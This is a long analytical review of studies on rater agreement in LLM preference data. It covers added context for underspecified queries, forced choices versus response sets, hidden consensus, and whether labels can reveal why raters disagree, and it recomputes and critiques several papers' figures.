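2. **Context for raters.** The models still answer the bare query, but raters also see the context.
3. **Context for both.** The models use the context to write their responses, and raters see it too.

Only "context for raters" isolates the effect of context on judgment, since under "context for both" the models also write different responses.

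The researchers chose three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For each pair and setting, three people judged each of 100 examples, for 2,700 ratings in total. They picked a response or declared a tie, and explained why. Five LLM judges rated the responses to all 1,881 queries, and no model judged a comparison that included its own response.

### What the agreement figures measure

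Agreement here is the share of ratings that match the most common answer for an example, averaged over all examples. With three raters, an example scores 100% if all of them agree and 66.7% if two do. When there are only two options, agreement therefore can't fall below 66.7%, and raters choosing at random would average 75%.

Ties add a third possible answer, so three raters can all differ, which gives a score of 33%. Raters who each called a random fifth of the pairs ties and chose at random on the rest would average about 65%.

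The measure also gives higher figures than the more common measure, the chance that two raters agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but the same labels would score about 86% on Malaviya and colleagues' measure.

### Small gains among people, larger ones among LLM judges

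Asterisks mark figures that differ significantly from the same row's figure without context.

| Model pair | Raters | No context | Context for raters | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | LLM judges | 68.0% | 78.3%* | 74.5%* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7%* |
| | LLM judges | 64.0% | 74.6%* | 74.9%* |
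| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | LLM judges | 73.2% | 81.0%* | 75.9%* |

Human agreement rose in all six comparisons, but the increase was significant in only one. In a 2025 summary of the work, Malaviya and colleagues write that context significantly improves agreement among both people and AI judges, a broader claim than these results support.

The differences may lack significance mostly because the samples are small. With 100 examples per setting, the margin of error on a difference is about 6 points. Pooled across the three model pairs, agreement rises by 4.1 points when raters are given context and by 5.7 points when both raters and models are, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. So context probably did help raters agree slightly more.

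The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often raters were unanimous. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash without context, the win rates exclude examples with no majority and match 33 wins, 40 losses and 9 ties, or 82 examples. On the other 18, the three raters must have given three different answers. An average of 70.7% then requires 30 unanimous examples and 52 on which two raters outvoted the third. The same calculation for every pair and setting gives these totals:

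| Answers from three people | No context | Context for raters | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two against one | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All different | 53 | 32 | 32 |
| Chance that two raters agree | 45% | 50% | 54% |

If raters called a fifth of the pairs ties and split their other choices evenly, these agreement rates correspond to kappas of about 0.13, 0.23 and 0.27, all of them low.

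The agreement figures for people and LLM judges aren't directly comparable, because the lowest possible figure is lower with five judges than with three. Five judges tossing coins would average 69% agreement, so the LLM judges also started out close to chance.

### Pairs that met different numbers of requirements

Malaviya and colleagues also report that agreement among human raters rose much more, by 9 to 15 points, on examples where one response met more of the stated requirements than the other. Agreement on these examples was between 77% and 83%. They take this as a sign that the follow-up questions give raters more objective grounds for choosing.

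However, the baseline row in that table mistakenly repeats the LLM judges' no-context figures (68.0%, 64.0% and 73.2%) instead of the human ones. Against the human baseline, the gains are 11 to 13 points.

Even the corrected comparison is uneven, because it compares a selected group of examples to all the examples judged without context. A response that meets more requirements may also be more thorough, so raters might have agreed on it anyway. The paper doesn't report human agreement on the same examples without context, which would be a fair baseline.

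### Which model wins

Context can also change which model comes out ahead. The clearest case is GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Majority verdict | No context | Context for raters | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o | 40% | 41% | 53% |
| People: Gemini | 49% | 51% | 33% |
| People: tie | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| LLM judges: GPT-4o | 39% | 54% | 68% |
| LLM judges: Gemini | 53% | 46% | 32% |
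| LLM judges: tie | 8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

People switched to preferring GPT-4o only when the models writing the responses also had the context. Their reversal is therefore better evidence of GPT-4o's ability to use context than of how people judge a given response. The LLM judges switched as soon as they were given the context themselves.

The human samples are small, so Gemini's 40–33 lead without context could easily be chance, and GPT-4o's later 48–30 lead is only borderline statistically significant. But human preference between Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 also reversed when both models had the context, from 54–39 for Jamba to 49–34 for Gemma. A leaderboard based on queries without context may therefore rank models differently from one based on queries that describe the user.

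### Reasons for choosing a response

Raters who don't know what the user needs may judge responses by whatever is easy to compare. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the raters' explanations by whether they were about surface qualities, such as style, tone and length, or content, such as correctness, completeness and fit with the context. Giving raters context reduced the share of explanations about surface qualities by 5 to 7 percentage points.

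Part of this shift comes from how the categories are defined. "Fits the context" counts as a content reason, and raters can give it only when they have a context. If the context asks for a short answer, a rater who prefers the shorter response is still judging length but can now say the response meets a requirement. The LLM judges were also instructed to mention which parts of the context the better response had covered.

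### The users that default responses suit

A model that answers an underspecified query without clarification has to rely on assumptions about the user, much as a rater does. To study GPT-4o's assumptions, Malaviya and colleagues chose 12 user characteristics, including expertise, age, income and culture, and collected up to 1,000 queries for each characteristic where it mattered. GPT-4o answered the queries without any context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user.

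The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults better than others.

The evidence for this second group of findings is thin. Human ratings for 75 queries correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income. The income result therefore depends largely on one model's estimates of what poorer users need.

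Telling GPT-4o about the user did not make its answers equally good for everyone. Gemini's ratings of the answers still varied considerably between groups of users, particularly by age, gender, and preferred length and level of detail.

These defaults make agreement harder to use as a measure of quality. Most of the human raters in the experiment lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. If a model's default answer suits people like the raters, they may all approve of it even if it serves other users badly.

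### Information or a checklist

Raters without a context chose a response or declared a tie. Raters given a context had to mark whether each response met each of the context's requirements, about nine on average, before choosing. The two settings therefore differed in procedure as well as information. A rater who has just marked one response as meeting seven requirements and the other as meeting five will be reluctant to choose the second, even if it seems like the better answer.

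The LLM judges were given stronger instructions than people were. They were told to check every requirement and choose the response that met more of them while giving the most relevant and complete answer. This probably explains why the LLM judges almost stopped giving ties, while people gave more ties overall. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), describing the user to LLM judges had the opposite effect and often turned their preference into a tie.

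Several experiments show that explicit criteria make judgments more consistent even when they contain no new facts about the user. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CheckEval*, broke quality standards down into yes/no questions, which raised average agreement among 12 LLM judges by 0.45. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had LLM judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Judges then contradicted themselves 16.1% less often when they saw the same pair in the opposite order. This result measures each judge's self-consistency rather than agreement between judges, but it shows that judges' standards shift from pair to pair unless the criteria are fixed.

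People also agree fairly well on checklist items when they know nothing about the user. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people checked pairs of responses against task-specific lists after the researchers removed the description of the user from the prompt. Their kappa on individual items was 0.619, but they agreed only weakly on some of the broader qualities they scored.

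Agreement rose in Malaviya and colleagues' study even though the contexts were invented, so a rise in agreement can't show that raters understand what the user wanted. To separate the effect of the context from that of the checklist, an experiment would need one group of raters who see the context without filling in a checklist and another who fill in a general checklist without seeing the context.

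### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with people and newer models. The closest studies use different tasks, and most have no comparison group without context.

*Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) compares ratings made with and without context, and does so without a checklist. Pairs of crowd workers rated how much sense odd sentences made, first alone and then within a situation written by a language model. The correlation between the two workers' ratings was low, at 0.164, and almost identical in both cases. Rating odd sentences differs greatly from choosing between chatbot responses, so this is only weak evidence that context alone may do little to improve agreement.

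Context can also improve judgments without improving agreement. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), four people judged who was being addressed in a virtual environment with several users. They were right 54.5% of the time from the wording alone, no better than chance. On different items that included a line of spatial information, they were right 71.6% of the time, but agreement stayed low (kappa 0.134 and 0.101). Two people who are each right 71.6% of the time and make independent errors will agree on only 59% of two-way choices.

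In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students compare answers to coding problems on behalf of a described user, either a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original problems, the students agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Agreement was lower when the prompts had been rewritten to suit the user. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the longer responses to these prompts were harder to compare, but they treat the lower agreement as inconclusive because it covers only 8 of the 32 comparisons. The 94% is also inflated, because they selected short comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed.

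A narrower question can also produce good agreement. For *PersEvalBench* (2026), annotators judged whether a response used information about the user too little, too much or appropriately. They agreed on 83.5% of 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.72. Many of the responses contained a deliberate error of this kind, which probably made the judgment easier than an ordinary preference judgment.

The quality of the criteria matters as much as having them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs in which the worse response often looks more impressive, and had experts write criteria from the prompt alone. For a walking tour for elderly people, for example, the criteria would include rest breaks. LLM judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' criteria than with criteria that models had written. Models wrote the contexts in Malaviya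 and colleagues' experiment, so better contexts might have had a larger effect. (Newer models may also write better ones.)

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), giving LLM judges information that explained a user's request consistently improved their safety judgments on one dataset but made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant information had almost no effect on most judges, so extra text alone doesn't account for the improvement.

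### Why raters still disagreed

In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, two raters without context disagreed on 55% of the pairs of responses. Disagreement fell to 50% when the raters were given context, a reduction of about a tenth. It fell to 46% when the models writing the responses were also given the context, a reduction of about a sixth from the original 55%. The contexts supplied most of what the broad definition of underspecification counts as missing. If that definition captured the real causes of disagreement, we would expect a larger fall.

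One reason may be that a context lists requirements without ranking them. For the Swiss holiday, one itinerary might fit the budget better while the other has more of the museums the user likes. Two raters can agree on every checklist item and still choose differently. The models in each pair were also close in overall quality, and when both had the context, their responses often met most of it, leaving only differences that were small or a matter of taste.

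Fatigue and haste are likely causes too. The researchers allowed seven minutes per example for a rater to read two responses, check each against about nine requirements, choose one, and write an explanation. Feng and colleagues' graduate-level raters took 7.3 minutes just to choose between answers of clearly different quality, and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar. Even with that much time, two people who saw the same pair in opposite orders gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), people chose responses on behalf of a famous person, and many reported feeling lost among the long texts.

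Finally, raters who know a few facts about a user may still struggle to judge a response as that user would. During a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy in chatbots, raters disagreed substantially because they found it hard to react as an elite climber or someone with a rare disease would. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) similarly reports that readers often misjudged what a text's writer had felt. Readers whose demographic background resembled the writer's did better, while giving language models the writer's demographic details helped only marginally. This suggests recruiting raters who resemble the intended users, but *EMPA* concludes that finding enough of them for every kind of user is rarely realistic.

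## Whether a prompt with several acceptable answers should get one label

Some of the disagreement that remains after raters receive context may arise because the rating form makes them pick one response. Two raters who both find either response acceptable will often pick different ones. Asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable separates these cases from real conflict. Forced choices are good at detecting slight preferences across a large dataset, but they don't reliably show which prompts are unclear, and in simulations they sometimes led researchers to select the wrong LLM judge.

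### Two panels with the same votes

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. They compare forced-choice ratings, where the rater selects one option, with response-set ratings, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. For example, a rater comparing responses A and B who selects both "A is better" and "B is better" thinks either verdict is reasonable.

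Suppose two panels of 100 raters judge the PostgreSQL pair. In the flexible panel, everyone accepts both verdicts and picks at random when forced to choose. In the divided panel, half the raters accept only the verdict for the description, and the other half only the verdict for the simulation.

| | Flexible panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "the description is better" | 0 | 50 |
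| Accept only "the simulation is better" | 0 | 50 |
| Accept both verdicts | 100 | 0 |
| Forced choices, description to simulation | about 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| Total who accept the verdict for the description | 100 | 50 |
| Total who accept the verdict for the simulation | 100 | 50 |

The two panels make the same forced choices, but their response sets are completely different. Members of the flexible panel all accept one another's verdicts, while each member of the divided panel rejects the verdict of half their colleagues.

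Most real panels would fall in between. If 40 of 100 raters accept both verdicts, 30 accept only the first, and 30 accept only the second, forced choices again split about 50 to 50, and two randomly chosen raters disagree half the time. But the chance that their response sets don't overlap is only 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18%.

Hiring more raters doesn't reveal their response sets, the answers each rater finds acceptable, because a forced choice between A and B measures only the share who chose A. Describing the response sets takes two numbers, the share who accept only A and the share who accept only B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no errors, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every opinion a rater could hold has its own option. A yes/no question can be fully specified by adding a "maybe" option and instructing raters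 always to use it when both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters who accept both answers will choose "maybe" and others will choose "yes" or "no".

### How much opposition a forced choice can add

Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment on Anthropic's data indicates how large this effect could be. Their raters could say they had no preference, and did so in 20% of direct comparisons. Counting a pair as compatible when either rater had no preference raises agreement from 59% to 81%, so the two raters chose opposite responses on only 19% of pairs.

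These figures imply that both raters had no preference on about 9% of pairs, and exactly one had no preference on about 22%. If the form had made these raters choose, and they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on half of these pairs, raising the share of pairs with opposing choices from 19% to about 35%. The true increase would probably be smaller, since some raters who report no preference lean slightly the same way as other raters.

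Ties also account for most of the mismatches described earlier between people's separate scores and their direct choices. In these cases, the person had given the two responses equal scores or declared no preference between them. The scores and the choice favored opposite responses only 12% of the time.

Raters still disagreed about different pairs in the two formats, and when Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the labels from both, overall agreement hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.44 to 0.45). Pairs of language models disagreed about different items again, which had an overlap of less than 0.07 with the items people disagreed about, though these models had at most 8 billion parameters. A developer who discards disputed pairs therefore discards some of them because the chosen format makes them hard to judge.

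### How forced choices can favour the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues mainly study how developers choose an LLM judge. Developers usually collect several human ratings for each item in a sample, reduce them to a majority label, and pick the judge that matches this label most often. This can go wrong when people and the judge accept the same answers but choose different ones if they have to pick only one.

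In an example from the paper, the two possible labels for an online comment are "toxic" and "not toxic". People who accept both labels choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, while the two judges, Z and W, choose "toxic".

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced choice of "toxic" | Total who accept "toxic" | Total who accept "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
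| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

(An LLM judge can give different answers to the same question, so its percentages come from asking it repeatedly.)

Z matches people's forced choices perfectly but is far off on their response sets, while W matches the response sets perfectly but not the forced choices. If a website removes comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this one based on response sets from people or W, but keep it based on those from Z.

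Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets by their mean squared error:

error = average over items of the sum over options of (judge's share − people's share)²

Here, each share is the proportion of response sets that include the option. W's error is 0, and Z's is (0.4 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.17. The paper gives Z's error as 0.01 because it lists Z's share for the second option as 60%, but the response sets that include that option add up to 100%. The correct figure strengthens the point.

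### Results from 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 existing rating tasks. The standard procedure selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments, rating the quality of news summaries, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. None asked raters to compare two responses, although the framework covers such comparisons. Guerdan and colleagues assessed how closely each judge's filtering matched people's decisions to allow or block items, and how well it estimated how common a property is, such as the share of a model's summaries that are fluent.

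In one of the worst cases, a common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first for judging the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On other tasks, the standard procedure still picked the best judge. The 31% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much a developer should typically expect to lose.

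The LLMs also varied widely in how they handled a forced choice. By asking them both for a single label and for every label they found acceptable, the researchers measured how often an LLM that had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For fluency, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across LLMs. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ less, but greater ability wouldn't in itself make an LLM break ties as people do.

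The main weakness of the experiments is that the human response sets were simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some fraction of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied that fraction over the range they had measured in the LLMs. They also assumed that people who chose the positive label would never have accepted the negative one, and that the fraction was the same for every item in a task, though in real data it would presumably be higher for unclear items. The results show how badly the standard procedure can fail under these assumptions, but not whether people actually respond this way.

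In another simulation, with 50 artificial judges, the forced-choice measures worked well when people and judges tended to break ties in the same direction, and failed when they didn't. Fully specifying the task also reduced the number of ratings needed, since one rating per item then led to as good a choice of judge as three per item on an underspecified task.

### When few response sets are available

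Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully where possible, with a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie", and otherwise collecting response sets.

Developers who already have a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. The sample shows how often someone who chooses one option would also accept the other, which gives an estimate for the rest of the data:

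share who accept B = share who chose B + share who chose A × chance that someone who chose A also accepts B

In the experiments, choosing a judge using a sample of 100 or 200 paired ratings (the paper gives both figures) worked almost as well as choosing one using complete response sets.

The correction is less useful for finding unclear prompts. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset resemble the flexible panel's and half resemble the divided panel's, and every pair splits raters evenly. Overall, half of the raters would also accept the option they didn't choose, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% acceptance for each verdict on every pair. The true figures are 100% for the flexible pairs and 50% for the divided ones. The average is right, but the corrected figures don't distinguish the two kinds of pair. Guerdan and colleagues use a single rate for all items because estimating one for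 each item would take many more ratings.

If only forced-choice ratings are available, the paper suggests using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the full distributions of human and LLM answers instead of their majority labels. The result depends on which distribution comes first. The main text recommends putting the human ratings first, but an appendix caption reports that this order performed poorly, so developers should test both.

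### Several acceptable responses and one winner

Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that pooled preferences measure something narrower than developers assume. When several responses are acceptable, choosing a single winner identifies the response that most people accept but discards the fact that other responses were acceptable too.

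They tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on topics such as language, religion and work. A language model wrote the prompts, drawing on topics from Malaysian online forums and podcasts, and three models each wrote one response per prompt. For each prompt, three participants judged whether each response was acceptable and briefly explained why. Participants could accept all, some or none of the responses.

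Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged (65%), and on 70% of occasions they accepted more than one response to a prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response that gave practical business advice. Two of them also accepted a response about the tension between the national language and workplace habits, which a single-winner rule would drop.

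Chua and colleagues call these extra responses a hidden consensus. However, the 79% is almost exactly what would result if participants had accepted each response at random, with a probability of 65%:

| | Observed | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepts more than one response | 70% | 72% |
| At least two responses have majority support | 79% | 80% |
| At least two responses have unanimous support | 21% | 18% |

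Participants gave reasons, so they probably weren't clicking at random. But the totals are little evidence that they agreed on which responses were acceptable. The totals show that participants were easy to satisfy, and with three judges per prompt, that alone is enough to give most prompts several responses with majority support.

Chua and colleagues address this concern by showing that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to accept ones with majority support (the correlation was −0.09). This is weak reassurance, because a response that one participant accepts reaches a majority if just one of the other two also accepts it, which would happen 88% of the time by chance.

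They also report that picking one winner distorts which responses look popular. Responses in position A won on 57 prompts, those in position B on 36, and those in position C on 14. Yet responses in position B were accepted most often overall, 220 times compared with 212 for A and 193 for C. Much of this distortion may come from how the analysis broke ties, since two or more responses tied for first place on 44 prompts and a rule that gives ties to the earlier letter would produce this pattern.

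The sample is small, and the researchers don't claim that it represents Malaysia. They chose prompts on which people's values were likely to differ, and they told participants that there was no single correct answer, which may have made the participants more lenient. Nobody made forced choices on the same responses, so the study can't show what a forced choice would have changed. Two responses can also both be acceptable when one is plainly more useful, and a reward model trained on comparisons scores both instead of discarding the less preferred one.

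The study still supports a modest version of its claim, that choosing a single winner doesn't show whether the losing responses were bad. Chua and colleagues suggest that forced choices may create the agreement that developers then find in their data. In the flexible panel, forced choices create disagreement, but the two effects are compatible because they occur at different stages. Raters who would accept either response split their choices between them, and a majority vote then turns those choices into one label with no sign of the disagreement.

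### The case for making raters choose

Forced choices are quick to collect, and their labels fit directly into Bradley-Terry training. Response sets become unwieldy as options are added. A five-point scale has 31 possible sets, and Guerdan and colleagues reduced one such scale to two options for this reason. They expect response sets to take more effort when there are many options, but perhaps less on simple tasks, because raters no longer have to struggle to choose between two reasonable answers. They didn't measure effort in either case.

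A better argument for forced choices is that they capture slight preferences. Suppose 55% of raters prefer clearer responses, but so weakly that most of them would call a typical pair a tie. Three forced choices on one pair reveal almost nothing about this preference. Over about 400 choices, though, a 55% share is two standard errors above an even split, so a reward model can learn the preference from many pairs. Raters' slight preferences seem to carry some information, since people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment repeated them more often than not. Response sets would lose such a preference if the rater marked both verdicts as reasonable.

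Raters who are paid per task may also overuse ties, because calling every difficult pair a tie saves time. Accepting every option in a response set saves just as much. Developers can't tell from the share of ties in a dataset how many raters were avoiding work, but they could find out by including pairs in which one response contains an obvious error and counting how often each rater declares a tie. An unjustified tie withholds information, but forcing a careless rater to choose can add a random, false preference that nobody can later tell from a real one.

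A tie can mean that the rater thinks both responses would suit any user equally well, that both are bad, or that the better one depends on what the user meant. Only the last meaning indicates an underspecified prompt, and a response set that includes both verdicts doesn't distinguish it from the others. If members of the flexible panel think either PostgreSQL response would please any user, the model can safely give either one. If they accept both because they can't tell what the user wanted, each response will disappoint some users, and the model may do better to ask.

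Developers can keep forced choices and still record whether raters find both responses acceptable. A rater could first choose a response and then answer a second question about whether the other choice would also be reasonable, with "yes, it depends on what the user meant" as one of the answers. The first answer preserves any slight preference, and the second distinguishes a panel whose raters would accept either response from one whose raters disagree about which is acceptable. Asking the second question on a random sample of pairs would limit the extra work and still show how often raters see more than one reasonable choice, but finding the individual prompts responsible would require asking it about every pair.

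## Whether labels can show that the prompt caused the disagreement

Ordinary labels can't show why raters disagreed, and each cause has a different remedy. A majority vote works against careless errors, a distribution of rewards captures lasting differences between raters, and added context or a clarifying question helps when the prompt is unclear. Ties and repeated judgments narrow the possibilities, but an unclear prompt can produce every pattern they reveal. To isolate the effect of an unclear prompt, researchers would need the same raters to judge the same pairs with and without knowing what the prompt's writer wanted.

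### Three quantities behind one split

The result Saravanan and colleagues proved for an even split is a special case of a theorem that covers any split. The theorem assumes that each rater has a stable hidden type, which can include their values, their standards or how they interpret the task. On each occasion, a rater prefers A, prefers B or has no preference, with probabilities that depend on their type. If the form requires a choice, raters with no preference pick A or B with equal probability. The theorem doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for how people choose.

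Three quantities then describe a preference pair:

- **Net preference (μ)** is the chance that a rater prefers A minus the chance that a rater prefers B.
- **Lasting disagreement (τ)** is the variance between raters in their own net preferences. It is 0 if all raters have the same tendencies, and 1 if they form two equal camps that never waver.
- **No-preference share (α)** is how often raters have no preference.

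Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. Any values of α and τ fit the labels perfectly as long as neither is negative and

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose 60% of labels favour A, so that μ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The no-preference share could then be anything from 0 to 80%. If that share is 0, lasting disagreement could be from 0 to 0.96. A million more labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not narrow either range.

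Four very different groups of raters would produce this split:

| Raters | Two raters disagree | Same rater changes sides | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prefers A on 60% of occasions and B on 40% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |
| Each prefers A on 20% of occasions and otherwise has no preference | 48% | 48% | 80% |

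### What ties, repeats and rater identities add

The last two columns of the table show why developers need both ties and repeats. With ties alone, they can't tell the first group from the second, and with repeats alone, they can't tell the first from the fourth.

Repeated judgments reveal lasting disagreement through a simple relation:

disagreement between two raters − disagreement between one rater's two answers = τ / 2

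A rater who picks A with probability p gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). Two randomly chosen raters also differ in their values of p, which adds twice the variance of p to their disagreement. In the third group, the difference is 48% − 40% = 8 points, so τ is 0.16.

The relation holds only if raters judge the pair afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, they will seem more consistent than they are, and too much of the disagreement will look lasting.

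The assumption that raters without a preference choose as if by a fair coin is also optimistic. Suppose nobody has a preference, but 60% of raters pick whichever response appears first. If A always appears first, it wins 60% of the labels. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when such habits are unknown, forced choices don't even determine μ. Randomising the order cancels a habit of picking the first response, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

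Allowing ties helps show whether the prompt caused a disagreement, especially if the form separates the reasons for a tie. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling emotions in text, treats "unclear" as meaning that the rater couldn't judge, as distinct from a negative or missing answer. A form for preference pairs could likewise have separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell what the user wanted".

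Rater identities also link one person's choices on different pairs. In the emotion data, they show that some people mark many more emotions than others, which would be impossible to see without the identifiers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method that minimises an average loss, as standard reward-model training does, can reliably estimate how much the value gap between two responses varies from person to person.

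Suppose the raters who chose the description of a PostgreSQL server also chose longer responses on most other prompts. A preference for length would then explain their choice at least as well as a different reading of the prompt. If their other choices don't predict this one, the cause is more likely to be something specific to the prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because a person's job or background can affect both their preferences and how they read a prompt.

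All of this takes far more data than developers usually collect. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 judgments that allowed ties. The method reliably identified which of three situations had generated the labels when it had both kinds of extra data, but it confused two of them when it had only one. MultiPref has four labels per pair, which is enough to estimate averages across a dataset but not to determine why people disagreed on a single prompt.

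### The argument that many labels record no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether raters had preferences at all before asking why those preferences differ. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers.

They sort unstable ratings into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the rater assembles on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from a problem such as misreading the task. The last is a genuine preference that hasn't fully settled.

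Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The same person had scored two closely matching items in 683 cases, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. That share overstates how often people changed their minds about the same thing, because only 65 of the 136 cases had identical prompts and identical responses, and the same model wrote both responses in only 44.

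The analysis of change over time is based on those 44 exact repeats, which Ghafouri and colleagues classified as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, so this one case produces three pairs of conflicting scores.

All 44 cases had to differ by at least 15 points to be included, so they can't be used to estimate how often people are inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the cases are also of little use for understanding ordinary preference data, since 18 of them involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. All 18 count as non-attitudes, but this nearly follows from the definition, which requires that the content give people no plausible basis for a preference.

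### Harm ratings and the 18.6% figure

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be equivalent, and on these, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request.

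One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompts may not be. Raters scored the second version 15 points lower on average. That version mentions increasing power output, which might have suggested a less sinister purpose. If so, some raters may have been responding to apparent intent as well as wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy:

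inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings

The variation in a person's ratings within a theme doesn't test whether they repeat their judgments, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm. Someone who rates mild privacy questions lower than serious ones will look more inconsistent than someone who gives them all a 90. Still, people's ratings varied less on average within a theme than in random sets of prompts, which suggests that most of them were following some standard.

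The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared verdicts from all raters with verdicts from only the more consistent half. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for another 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the reported 18.6%, but removing the less consistent raters accounts for only 17 of them.

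Even the 17 reversals don't show that inconsistency was the cause. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing any group that rates harm 13 points lower will change the verdict on some borderline prompts, and Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels.

PluriHarms also contains evidence of stable judgments. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their ratings. Some of that improvement may come from habits such as always scoring high, but the improvement would be hard to explain if most ratings were arbitrary.

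### How often people repeat their choices

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a more direct estimate. Without seeing their earlier answers, raters chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), counting strong and slight preferences together. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 57% to 78%, and it would be wider if it accounted for there being only ten raters.

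The other 24 answers may not all have been reversals, because the form allowed ties and some people may have switched from a slight preference to none. All 75 comparisons began with a preference. With ties as an option, someone answering at random would have matched an earlier preference only about 41% of the time.

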